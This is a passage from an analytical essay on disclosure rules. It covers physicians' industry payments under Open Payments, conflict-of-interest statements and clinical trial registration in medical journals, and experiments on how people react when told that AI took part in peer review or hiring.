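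The national totals have kept growing. CMS counts $14.67 billion in payments for 2025, which Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026) reports as a record. About $9.5 billion of that was for research. General payments, which include meals, speaking and consulting, came to $3.92 billion, up from $3.33 billion in the CMS figures for 2024. These totals have no comparison group and would presumably have grown without a register too, but they do show that publicity has not ended the payments. The growth is likely to be among the physicians who receive the most. Lexchin cites research showing that between 2014 and 2018 the share of physicians who took industry money fell in every specialty, but those who received more than $50,000 a year continued to receive as much or more.

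### Patients' trust

Supporters of the Sunshine Act hoped that patients would use the register and that openness would strengthen trust in doctors, but very few patients have used it. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which fewer than 5% of American adults knew about their physicians' payments or had used the website. In the paper's own survey, only about 3% knew whether their doctor had received payments, although about 65% of patients see a doctor who has.

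Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same people in September 2014, mostly just before the first data release, and again two years later. They analysed 1,388 adults who had kept the same doctor, using residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont as the comparison group. Trust in one's own doctor, on a scale from 5 to 25, started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points, or 2.7%, relative to the comparison group. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points.

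People lost trust without knowing whether their own doctor took money, so they probably also lost trust in some doctors who took none. In Stanford Health Policy's *An unintended consequence of Open Payments database*, Michelle Mello, one of the researchers, calls this "a kind of spillover reputational damage to the one-third who don't". Mello and colleagues suspect that press coverage caused the loss of trust, because it concentrated on doctors who received very large sums. The median payment in 2015 was $201 a year.

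This account is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people had seen the coverage. The comparison group was also small, with only 144 people in three states, and anything else that affected trust differently in those states would distort the result. When Kanter and colleagues compared only states in the Northeast, the fall in trust was not quite statistically significant. They suggest that newspapers such as *The Boston Globe* had already spread news of the Massachusetts law across the region.

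Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment to test what happens when patients do get the information. They worked with a large American teaching hospital and 1,903 patients who had appointments with doctors earning more than $20,000 a year from industry. Some patients received a disclosure of their doctor's payments with their appointment reminder letter, and others received the usual letter. Those who received the disclosure knew more about the payments afterwards, but they were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment and did not trust their doctor or the hospital significantly less. Explaining the risks or benefits of industry ties in the letter made no difference either.

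The experiment had 867 survey responses, which may be too few to detect a drop as small as the one in the national survey. Patients had also already chosen their doctor when the letter arrived, and cancelling an appointment is inconvenient. Even so, these doctors were among the better paid by industry, and their patients were told about the payments in writing. *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a British study of how health professionals declare conflicts, describes an earlier American trial in which mailed disclosures also left trust unchanged overall. In that trial, about a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

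Together, the survey and the experiment suggest that the public's distrust was poorly targeted. Patients who learned that their own doctor took large sums did not trust that doctor measurably less, while general publicity seems to have reduced trust in some doctors who had done nothing to lose it.

### Who the doctors thought was watching

The timing of the changes in prescribing is also evidence that an informed audience did not cause them. Chao and Larkin found that the fall in Massachusetts occurred before the state released any data, so patients' use of the data could not have caused it. Under the national law, new prescriptions for brand-name statins had fallen by 10.9% relative to the comparison group by August 2014, the month before the register opened, and they changed little afterwards.

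The early fall in Massachusetts is weaker evidence for restraint, because limits on gifts and meals would also have had an effect from the first day. The national result is harder to explain that way. Doctors nationally seem to have responded to the prospect of disclosure, as one would expect if they thought somebody would look. Li and colleagues suggest that the debate over the law may instead have reminded doctors how much industry influences prescribing and how much brand-name drugs cost. In that case, some of the effect came from the argument for the register, and publishing the names may have added little.

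Restraint is still the better supported of the two routes, and the confidential state registers are a good reason to think that publicity matters to it. Doctors may have cared more about the opinion of journalists, employers and colleagues, who can also search the register, than about that of their patients. But most of the restraint was in small things such as lunches, and many doctors with lucrative consulting work kept it. The restraint may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues' data end in 2015, and doctors have had more than a decade to notice how few patients look them up.

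## Conflict statements and trial registration in medical journals

American companies must report what they pay physicians, but medical journals rely on authors to declare their own conflicts of interest. More than 5,400 journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of leading journals. Authors list outside support for their work and their financial ties over the past 36 months with any company that could be considered broadly relevant to it. In the form's own example, authors testing a lung cancer drug should list their ties with every company that works on diagnosing or treating any cancer.

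Fewer journals have conflict-of-interest policies for editors and reviewers than for authors. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025) reviewed 81 studies of these policies. In the median survey, 97% of journals had a policy for authors and 32% had one for editors. Policies for reviewers were also much less common than policies for authors.

Journals rarely verify authors' conflict statements. *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases* (El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 17% of journals reported having a procedure for verifying them, and only half of those gave details. Even these journals often checked a statement only after a reviewer or reader had raised a concern.

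### How often statements and payment records differ

Researchers have checked the statements instead, usually against Open Payments. El-Rayess and colleagues found 27 studies that compared authors' statements with payment records. In the median study, 81% of authors' statements did not fully match the records. Among studies that counted complete mismatches, a median of 43% of authors had declared none of their recorded payments. Both figures cover only authors whom companies had reported paying, so they do not apply to medical authors in general.

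*Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 40 studies of such discrepancies and found that the rate of omission depended on what was counted. About 66% of authors had left something out, but 81% of articles had incomplete statements, because one author's omission is enough. Authors had failed to declare 79% of payments but only 33% of the money, because most of the omitted payments were for things like meals and travel. The studies varied so much that Taheri and colleagues call the pooling exploratory, and the share of undeclared money could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 58%.

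Disclosure is no better in the best-known journals. *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors* (Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues, 2022) started with all 394 randomised trials published in 2017 in JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). It kept the 62 whose first and last authors were both physicians with complete records in Open Payments, a total of 118 authors. Of the 106 who had received payments, 20 declared everything they should have and 86 (81%) did not, including 33 who declared nothing.

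The 23 best-paid authors received $6.32 million over three years, 84.5% of all the money in the sample, and did not declare $3 million of it. NEJM published each author's original disclosure form and JAMA printed a list at the end of the article, but the journals' disclosure rates did not differ significantly.

The rates have not clearly improved since. MedPage Today's *Rheumatology Journals Rife With Faulty Conflict-of-Interest* (2023) reported that 87% of authors with industry ties in three rheumatology journals had not declared them fully. The 2025 review found no trend over time, and the share of complete matches in its studies ranged from 1% to 94%. The highest figures came from groups in which most people had received no payments and truthfully declared none. Among orthopaedic authors who had received at least $1 million from a single device maker, only 15% consistently named the company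 in their articles.

### Why a mismatch may not be concealment

In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had not declared in leading journals the millions of dollars he received from drug and health care companies. Baselga resigned within days, and a few months later the drug company AstraZeneca hired him to run its cancer research. El-Rayess and colleagues cite the case as an example of vague rules that leave authors to judge which payments are relevant.

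The undeclared share is much lower when researchers count only relevant payments. In one sports medicine journal, it was 83% for all payments and 25% for relevant ones. Two studies of plastic surgery, also in the review by El-Rayess and colleagues, found 64% and 20% in one case and 63% and 6% in the other. An author who leaves out a lunch with the maker of an unrelated product may be following the rule.

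The records are also an imperfect standard because they can be wrong or incomplete. In seven studies that checked authors' declarations against companies' reports, between 23% and 85% of the declarations had no match. Some of those ties may have been with foreign companies or others that had no duty to report. A physician who finds a false entry has to go through a laborious process to dispute it. Researchers can also make mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name or failing to recognise a subsidiary of a company that the author declared.

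Only one study in the review by Taheri and colleagues asked physicians why they had omitted payments. It examined what five makers of hip and knee implants had paid surgeons who took part in an annual meeting. Of the 91 surgeons with undeclared payments, 36 replied. Fourteen said the payment was unrelated to their presentation, and five said they had misunderstood the requirements. Four said they had declared the payment but the organisers had left it out of the programme. Others blamed a co-author or their own oversight. People are unlikely to admit in a survey that they hid a payment, so these answers can't show how many did.

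The same study found that surgeons had declared 79% of payments directly related to their presentations and 49% of unrelated ones. They evidently considered relevance, but still omitted about a fifth of the directly related payments. Taheri and colleagues doubt that physicians judge relevance well. Across the studies that examined the question, a median of 45% of undeclared payments were directly or indirectly related to the work.

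Baraldi and colleagues counted payments from any company with a product related to the trial's subject. By that standard, only 1% to 4% of the money at each journal came from unrelated companies. The standard is close to the disclosure form's wording, but it counts a lunch about a cholesterol drug if the company also sells something for the condition in the trial. They describe incomplete disclosure as a problem of process rather than people, and take no position on the authors' intentions. I think the lower figures better measure concealment, while the higher ones better measure how incomplete the published statements are, which is what matters to someone reading an article.

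Baraldi and colleagues took between one and three hours to check each author. At that rate, checking the first and last author on all 394 trials would have taken one person between five months and a little over a year. Two of the richest journals in medicine could presumably afford that, but smaller journals might find it harder.

### What reviewers do with a declared conflict

An accurate conflict statement is of little use if evaluators do not act on it. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether reviewers do so, using a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. Editors there see authors' conflict statements, but reviewers normally see neither the statements nor the authors' names. Between June 2014 and January 2018, software sent the statements to about half of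 the reviewers within a day after they received a manuscript. Each paper's first reviewer was randomly assigned to receive the statements or not, and later reviewers alternated, so most papers had reviewers of both kinds. The editors handling the papers did not know about the trial.

The journal sent out 1,480 manuscripts during the trial, and 838 people reviewed them. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on how desirable it was to publish. The main analysis covered the 888 manuscripts that had at least one completed review from each group.

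| Manuscripts | Number | Average score, statement shown | Average score, statement not shown | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors declared a conflict | 319 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors declared no conflict | 569 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Authors declared commercial funding | 115 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

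Seeing the statement made no significant difference. The journal's editors had said in earlier research that a change of about 0.4 points would alter their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough that every interval in the table excludes a fall of that size, including the one for commercial funding, where the numbers are smallest. Reviewers also scored seven specific qualities, such as methods and objectivity. Those who had seen the statement scored the accuracy of the abstract slightly higher. This was the only one of the seven differences whose interval excluded zero, and it could easily be chance among so many comparisons.

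After submitting their reviews, 80% of reviewers answered a survey. Most of those who had received the conflict statement remembered it, and reviewers generally thought conflicts of interest were important and believed they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers averaged 2.67, compared with 2.69 for their actual scores. Of 221 reviewers asked whether the statement had affected their written comments, 81% said not at all.

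John and colleagues blame a lack of guidance for their finding that disclosures did not affect reviews. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid the authors could recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another expert, and journals don't say which. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), an announcement from the university of one of the researchers, gives the same explanation. The explanation fits the theory that people ignore a disclosure when they don't understand how the conflict skews the advice, but the trial did not test it, since no group of reviewers received instructions.

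Another explanation is that many declared conflicts were not worth acting on. Authors reported government funding more often than commercial funding, and few people would mark down a study because a public agency paid for it. Reviewers rated their agreement that the authors had significant conflicts on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.11 for papers with a declared conflict and 1.35 for other papers, so reviewers had understood the statements, but most evidently did not think the conflicts were serious. The result for commercial funding suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

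The trial could not measure whether disclosure makes authors more careful. Authors in both groups had filled in the same form, and any who turned down a consulting fee or toned down a conclusion because of it would have done so before the software assigned a reviewer. John and colleagues mention this possibility. They also did not measure whether editors, who see many more manuscripts than reviewers do, make better use of the statements. But during those four years, no editor rejected a manuscript before review because of a declared conflict.

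### Physicians who did mark down industry trials

An earlier experiment suggested that readers do discount industry-funded research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in NEJM, gave 269 physicians short summaries of three invented drug trials. They varied each trial's rigour and whether the summary listed industry funding, funding from the National Institutes of Health (the main public funder of medical research in the US) or no funder. The physicians recognised good methods and were most willing to prescribe the drugs from the most rigorous trials. But they rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, whatever the quality of the methods.

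NEJM's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, objected that physicians should judge a trial on its full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the journal's own blog, defends the physicians who discounted company-funded trials. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, change the main outcome after seeing the data or never publish the unfavourable trials, and this may not be visible in a summary or even in a full article. On this view, the funder's name gives readers information that the methods section lacks. I think this is a good reason for some discount, but it doesn't show that the physicians' discount was the right size, and they applied it to rigorous trials too.

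The design of the experiment may explain why these physicians reacted to funding when the reviewers at *Annals* ignored conflicts, which is the more important question for disclosure rules. Kesselheim's participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. They also read several summaries in a row, which made the funder stand out. John and colleagues point out that clinicians in such experiments know they are expected to distrust industry. They add that disclosing conflicts had no effect in the one earlier study that showed each person a single summary.

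Other experiments also found less discounting than Kesselheim's. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding for a fictitious antipsychotic did not change how reliable or relevant they thought the results were. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. The *Annals* experiment tested people doing their ordinary work, so it is the best guide to how reviewers will respond to a statement sent by email.

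### No registration, no publication

Medical journals have been much more successful with another rule, trial registration. Companies and researchers could once leave out a trial if they disliked the result, or present whichever outcome looked best as the one they had planned to measure. Registration makes both harder, because the trial and its main outcome are on public record before anyone knows the result. The US government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and federal law already required sponsors to register some trials. In a review covering May to July 2004, cited in *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, found that the NIH had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered 66% of theirs.

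In 2004 the ICMJE announced that its member journals would not consider a trial for publication unless it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials starting from July 1, 2005, and researchers had until September 13 to register those already under way. Only twelve journals were members, but they were among the most prestigious in medicine, and many others adopted the rule.

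Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) measured the effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. The registry grew by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 trials to 22,714. Some of this was a rush to enter old trials before the deadline, but the growth continued. By April 2007, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*, the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week, compared with an average of roughly 50 a week in its first five years.

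There was no comparison group, and public pressure was building at the same time, as scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil drew attention to unpublished results. Still, the timing suggests that the journals drove the increase in registration. Zarin, who directed the registry, says in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had been calling for registries for years, and that the "avalanche" of registration began only with the ICMJE's announcement. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that the sharpest rise before the deadline came from universities. Academic careers depend on publishing, so a threat to publication should have the most effect there.

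The rule got companies to register trials, but it did not ensure that the records were useful. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left the main outcome blank for 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months, and that the other entries varied greatly in how specific they were. A blank or vague entry lets a company choose its main outcome later. Editors could quickly check whether a trial had a registration number, but they had to read the record to see whether it stated a specific outcome.

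Compliance was still incomplete a decade later. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% in advance, and 69% had led to a published article. Since more trials were published than were registered in advance, some journals were publishing trials that the ICMJE's policy would have excluded.

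### Fines that stayed on paper

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the main data collection, whether or not a journal publishes them. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains that the FDA can post a public notice against a sponsor that fails to post results and fine it up to $10,000, and that the government can withhold federal grants. If the sponsor still does not comply, the fine can rise by up to $10,000 a day. Detailed regulations followed in 2016, and in February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty also covered trials from the decade before those regulations.

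DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the regulations. About 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and about 64% had reported at all. Industry sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials complied much more often than those that ran few. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018. At the time of the study the FDA had not fined anyone, and it issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

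On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. According to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), the agency found that 29.6% of eligible studies had no submitted results. This is lower than the 36% in the *Lancet* study, but the two counts were made with different methods, so compliance may not have risen by that much.

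Applied to 3,000 trials, the maximum fine would total $30 million a day. Yet the reminders, sent nearly nineteen years after the Act, were not a formal enforcement action. An FDA spokesperson, quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, described them as "designed to promote voluntary compliance", with notices and fines to follow if sponsors did not respond. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* quotes the agency calling them "an extra step" before it considered further action.

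Even so, the law has probably had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that about 90% of the universities' trials had no summary results on the American registry in October 2020, and nearly all of those were outside the American law. Some may have reported results elsewhere, and British universities differ from American drug companies in many ways. But the gap in reporting is wide, which suggests that many sponsors obey a legal duty without being fined, perhaps because their lawyers insist on it or they worry about their reputation.

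### What the journals' condition had that the fine lacked

Deterrence depends on both the likelihood and the size of a penalty, and for years the chance of a fine was close to zero. The fine was the heavier sanction on paper, since a sponsor a hundred days late could owe $1 million, whereas a journal could only decline an article.

A journal that applied the ICMJE's condition was almost certain to catch a violation. Every author who wanted to publish had to come to the editor, who needed only to look up a registration number and compare the registration date with the date enrollment began. The author had to prove compliance, and the editor could refuse the paper if the proof was missing. The FDA had to find the overdue trials itself, establish that the law covered each one, send a warning, wait for a reply and then begin a formal proceeding, which the company or university could contest,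 before it could impose a penalty.

Researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone, when they do not yet know the result and most still hope to publish it in a good journal. By the time results are due, a company knows whether it wants anyone to see them. If the drug failed, a journal's refusal to publish is no threat, so it could not replace the fine. Academic researchers may already have published their article by then and have little to gain from the extra paperwork.

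The ICMJE's members also acted together. A single journal that refused unregistered trials would have lost papers to its rivals, but an author rejected by all the leading journals had to publish in a less prestigious one. The California figures suggest that the registration requirement weakens as more journals are willing to overlook it.

Journals can refuse an article whose authors have not properly declared their payments, just as they can refuse an unregistered trial, but they generally check only that a conflict statement exists. Checking registration requires only a number and a date. Verifying a conflict statement takes hours and a judgment about relevance, and an editor who finds an omission has to decide whether it was deliberate. Baraldi and colleagues propose that American physicians submit a link to their Open Payments record with each manuscript, which would let editors compare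 the statement with the record, with almost no effort from the author. This would not settle what counts as relevant, and it would work only where a public register exists. No such register covers most foreign authors or the use of AI.

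## Experiments on telling people that AI took part in an evaluation

Reviewers may reasonably worry about what an editor will think of them if they admit using a chatbot. Authors and job applicants may also react when they learn that AI is helping to judge them.

### The trust penalty

*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Schilke and Reimann of the University of Arizona, compared trust in people who disclosed using AI for a task with trust in people who did not. The study included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the business technology magazine Verdict. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements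 disclosed AI use. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it regularly.

The grading experiment is the closest to peer review, but the students, like authors, were having their own work judged. An editor has other reports on the same paper and so can better assess the reviewer.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy that occurs when people who admit to using AI seem to have departed from the proper way of doing the job. If so, the penalty could shrink as AI becomes ordinary and people's sense of what is proper changes. In their account for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether this will happen.

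An AI label doesn't always lower people's opinion of the work itself. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told some that a human had written it, some that AI had, and some nothing. The labels made no reliable difference to how creative, original or enjoyable people found the story. But people thought the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write, typically about two and a half hours. A label that suggests little effort should do more damage to a review, because readers can enjoy a story without caring how long it took, while editors rely on a reviewer having checked things they can't easily check themselves.

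### What a reviewer gains by declaring

Schilke and Reimann also found that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This gives a reviewer a reason to declare AI use, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose declaring it lowers the editor's trust in the reviewer by 16%, the same drop as for the professor, and exposure would destroy that trust completely. A reviewer who cared only about the editor's trust should declare if the chance of exposure is above 16%. If exposure would lower that trust by only a third, the chance would have to be nearly 50%.

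The real chance is probably much lower at most journals, since even a direct complaint like Hong's may not convince the editor.

Some reviewers may not mind losing an editor's trust, since most are unpaid and the main consequence may be fewer requests to review. Those who want their report to influence the decision have more to lose by declaring AI use. Advisers who admit a conflict of interest sometimes become more persuasive, as the surgeon with a bias towards surgery did, but nothing in Schilke and Reimann's results suggests that admitting AI use has the same effect.

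How a journal asks about AI use may also affect whether reviewers disclose it. Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with silence, and a reviewer can stay silent without feeling dishonest. If a form asks every reviewer whether they used AI, those who did must either admit it or lie, and some who would have stayed silent will not lie.

### Applicants who learn that AI will assess them

Telling applicants about AI can change who applies. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States and received 726 applications. They invited all the applicants to answer five written interview questions, telling some that AI software would evaluate the answers and the rest that a hiring team would.

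The share of women who completed the application rose from 51.6% when they expected human evaluators to about 69% when they expected AI. Among men, it fell from 60.4% to about 48%. Applicant quality did not change noticeably. Women made up 22% of those who finished under the human notice and 29% under the AI notice, although this difference could be due to chance. Only about 55 women received the AI notice, so the size of the effect on them is also uncertain.

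Avery and colleagues then surveyed 129 people who work in tech. Women expected more bias against them from a hiring team than from AI, while men expected no difference. Both groups expected more competition for a job if the employer used AI, which may explain why men dropped out. The invitations included no evidence about whether the software was fair, so applicants were acting on what they already believed about AI.

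*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, reports an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which notice reduced participation overall. Participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would match them with employers than among those who expected human matching or those who learned nothing about the method. The comparison with the group that learned nothing is the most useful for judging a duty of notice, because without such a duty an employer could use AI and say nothing. The reactions were strongest among people with a background in science or technology, so familiarity with AI did not prevent them.

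The format of an interview can also put people off. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,000 applicants for tech jobs. Requiring applicants to record answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 53% compared with having no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 20%. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews. The 53% covers interviews assessed by AI and by people, so it does not measure the effect of telling applicants that AI is involved. But the results suggest that women who would prefer an AI assessor may still be deterred by the kind of interview that often comes with one.

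### How applicants change their answers

Telling applicants that AI will assess them also affects how they describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, which found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect AI to assess them. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI.

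This could change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose that cut-off themselves, and people's answers vary from day to day, so some of the 27% might have moved above the cut-off even with the same assessor. When participants had to rank their own qualities to win a place in a research pool, they still ranked the analytical ones higher under AI assessment, but the difference was small.

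The shift seems to come from a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. It disappeared when participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations about the AI might be wrong. It shrank but did not disappear when they read that AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision, an assurance employers often give.

Applicants may adjust their behaviour even when an employer doesn't disclose that it uses AI. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who or what would assess them, but most suspected that an algorithm was heavily involved. Those who suspected it more strongly were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour. A notice explaining what the AI looks for might correct mistaken beliefs, but applicants could then adjust their behaviour to match it.

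### Applicants who can choose

Many applicants do not object to AI if it is convenient. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each of 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision.

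Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose an AI interview, likely in part because the AI could interview them at any time, including immediately. The procedure may also have raised the figure, because applicants who did not choose in time received a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, and they were more likely to start the job and still be there a month later. A revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall but found the AI less natural. In the survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. About 5% of AI interviews ended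 because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Jabarian declares an unpaid advisory position at the firm, accepted after the study was complete.

The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored those interviews higher than their own, but relied on the scores less when deciding whom to hire and gave more weight to a language test. Recruiters who considered interviews more important than tests changed their approach the most. Overall, recruiters still seem to have given the AI's interviews some weight.

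Letting applicants choose between an AI interviewer and a recruiter also gives the employer information about them. Those who chose AI scored lower on the language test (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6) and the analytical test (47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100). In a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, weaker applicants end up worse off when firms take the choice into account than when firms assign interviewers at random, even if the applicants know that their choice counts. If the firm ignores the choice, applicants gain but the firm makes worse hires. For the choice to protect applicants, an employer would therefore have to hide it from the people who make hiring decisions.

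### A conference that labelled its AI reviews

The AAAI-26 conference told both authors and reviewers which reviews came from AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and cost less than a dollar per paper. Each AI review appeared beside at least two human reviews, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace a human reviewer.

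The conference then asked authors, reviewers and the officials who oversee them to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (0.38), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and made more unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The AI reviews were useful to 54% of respondents and not useful to 20%.

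People chose whether to respond, and Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and officials did. This may be partly because the AI reviews came without scores. An author who has received a low score from a human reviewer may not judge that reviewer's comments generously.

All the AI reviews in the AAAI survey were labeled, so it can't be used to tell whether the label raised or lowered their ratings. A direct test would give some authors a labeled review and others the same review without the label. In the blind comparison that King and Worthington cite, editors also preferred AI reviews on most criteria. The two comparisons used different systems and questions, but their similar results suggest that the AAAI label did not lower ratings much.

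If the trust penalty comes from lost legitimacy, AAAI's AI reviews should have avoided much of it, because the conference had commissioned them, nobody had presented them as their own work, and the human reviewers still did their jobs. A reviewer who declares that a chatbot wrote their report has none of these advantages. Yet even at AAAI, many of the people who left written comments objected that AI undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

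Only 13.8% of the reviewers and officials said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. They may have discounted the AI reviews, or the reviews may have confirmed what they already thought. About half believed the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

### Does disclosure punish honesty?

Some researchers object that disclosure rules punish the people who follow them. In a 2025 discussion on the blog The Philosophers' Cocoon, *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage*, a non-native English speaker had used AI only to polish a paper's language. They had declared this, as the journal required, and were anxious about how it would look. One commenter said such a declaration would make them "slightly negatively disposed towards the manuscript". Another, who reviews often, wanted to see these declarations but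 said no journal had ever passed one on.

*AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) examines 15 public policy documents from 10 organisations, including the publishers Elsevier and Springer Nature and the AI conference NeurIPS. Nine organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth bans AI-written text. None tells reviewers how to interpret a disclosure, and none has a specific complaints procedure for authors who think that one counted against them. Only the publisher Wiley states that AI use is not grounds for rejection, and it does so in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never see.

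Li argues that this teaches authors to under-report their AI use. The paper cites an experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in which disclosing AI help lowered readers' average ratings of a text and made the ratings more varied. It also cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. The survey does not show that they failed to disclose it because they feared a penalty, since some may have thought the use too trivial to mention or faced no rule that required disclosure.

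The trial of conflict statements at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* showed that missing guidance doesn't always lead to a penalty. AI disclosures may get a stronger reaction because, as Li points out, some reviewers object to AI itself.

Li proposes guidelines against rejecting a paper or lowering its score merely because its authors declared AI use. Li would apply them to every type of use and let authors complain if they think a declaration affected the outcome. Li also wants reviewers to treat a disclosure as evidence of the author's integrity. This goes too far, because an honest answer about AI use is only weak evidence that the rest of the work is honest.

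### When less trust is justified

Some loss of trust may be reasonable. Editors ask about AI use because it may affect how much they can rely on a report, so a rule that stopped them from acting on the answer would defeat much of the purpose of asking.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence for giving AI reviews less weight. It examined the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where 8,015 papers had at least one review classed as human and one classed as AI. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for AI scores. Human scores also did better among papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

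This comparison measures agreement with the conference's decisions, which may have been wrong. The officials who made them could read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked machine-written. All the scores together predicted the decisions better than the human scores alone, so the comparison is not a reason to discard the AI reviews altogether.

King and Worthington's own comparison favoured AI reviews, which suggests the opposite. The right adjustment probably depends on the system and on how the reviewer used it. Schilke and Reimann's results can't determine how large the adjustment should be, because a fall in trust doesn't show how much trust the person deserved to begin with.

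More detailed declarations would help readers judge this. In the experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues, the penalty was greater when AI had generated content than when it had only edited the text, so readers do take the type of use into account. Li's own paper names three AI tools and describes what they did. One made a first pass at collecting and classifying the policy documents, and Li then checked its work against the official sources. Someone who doubts Li's findings would know from this which step to examine, which they could not learn from a statement that the author "used AI".

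## Medical journals that ask reviewers and authors about AI

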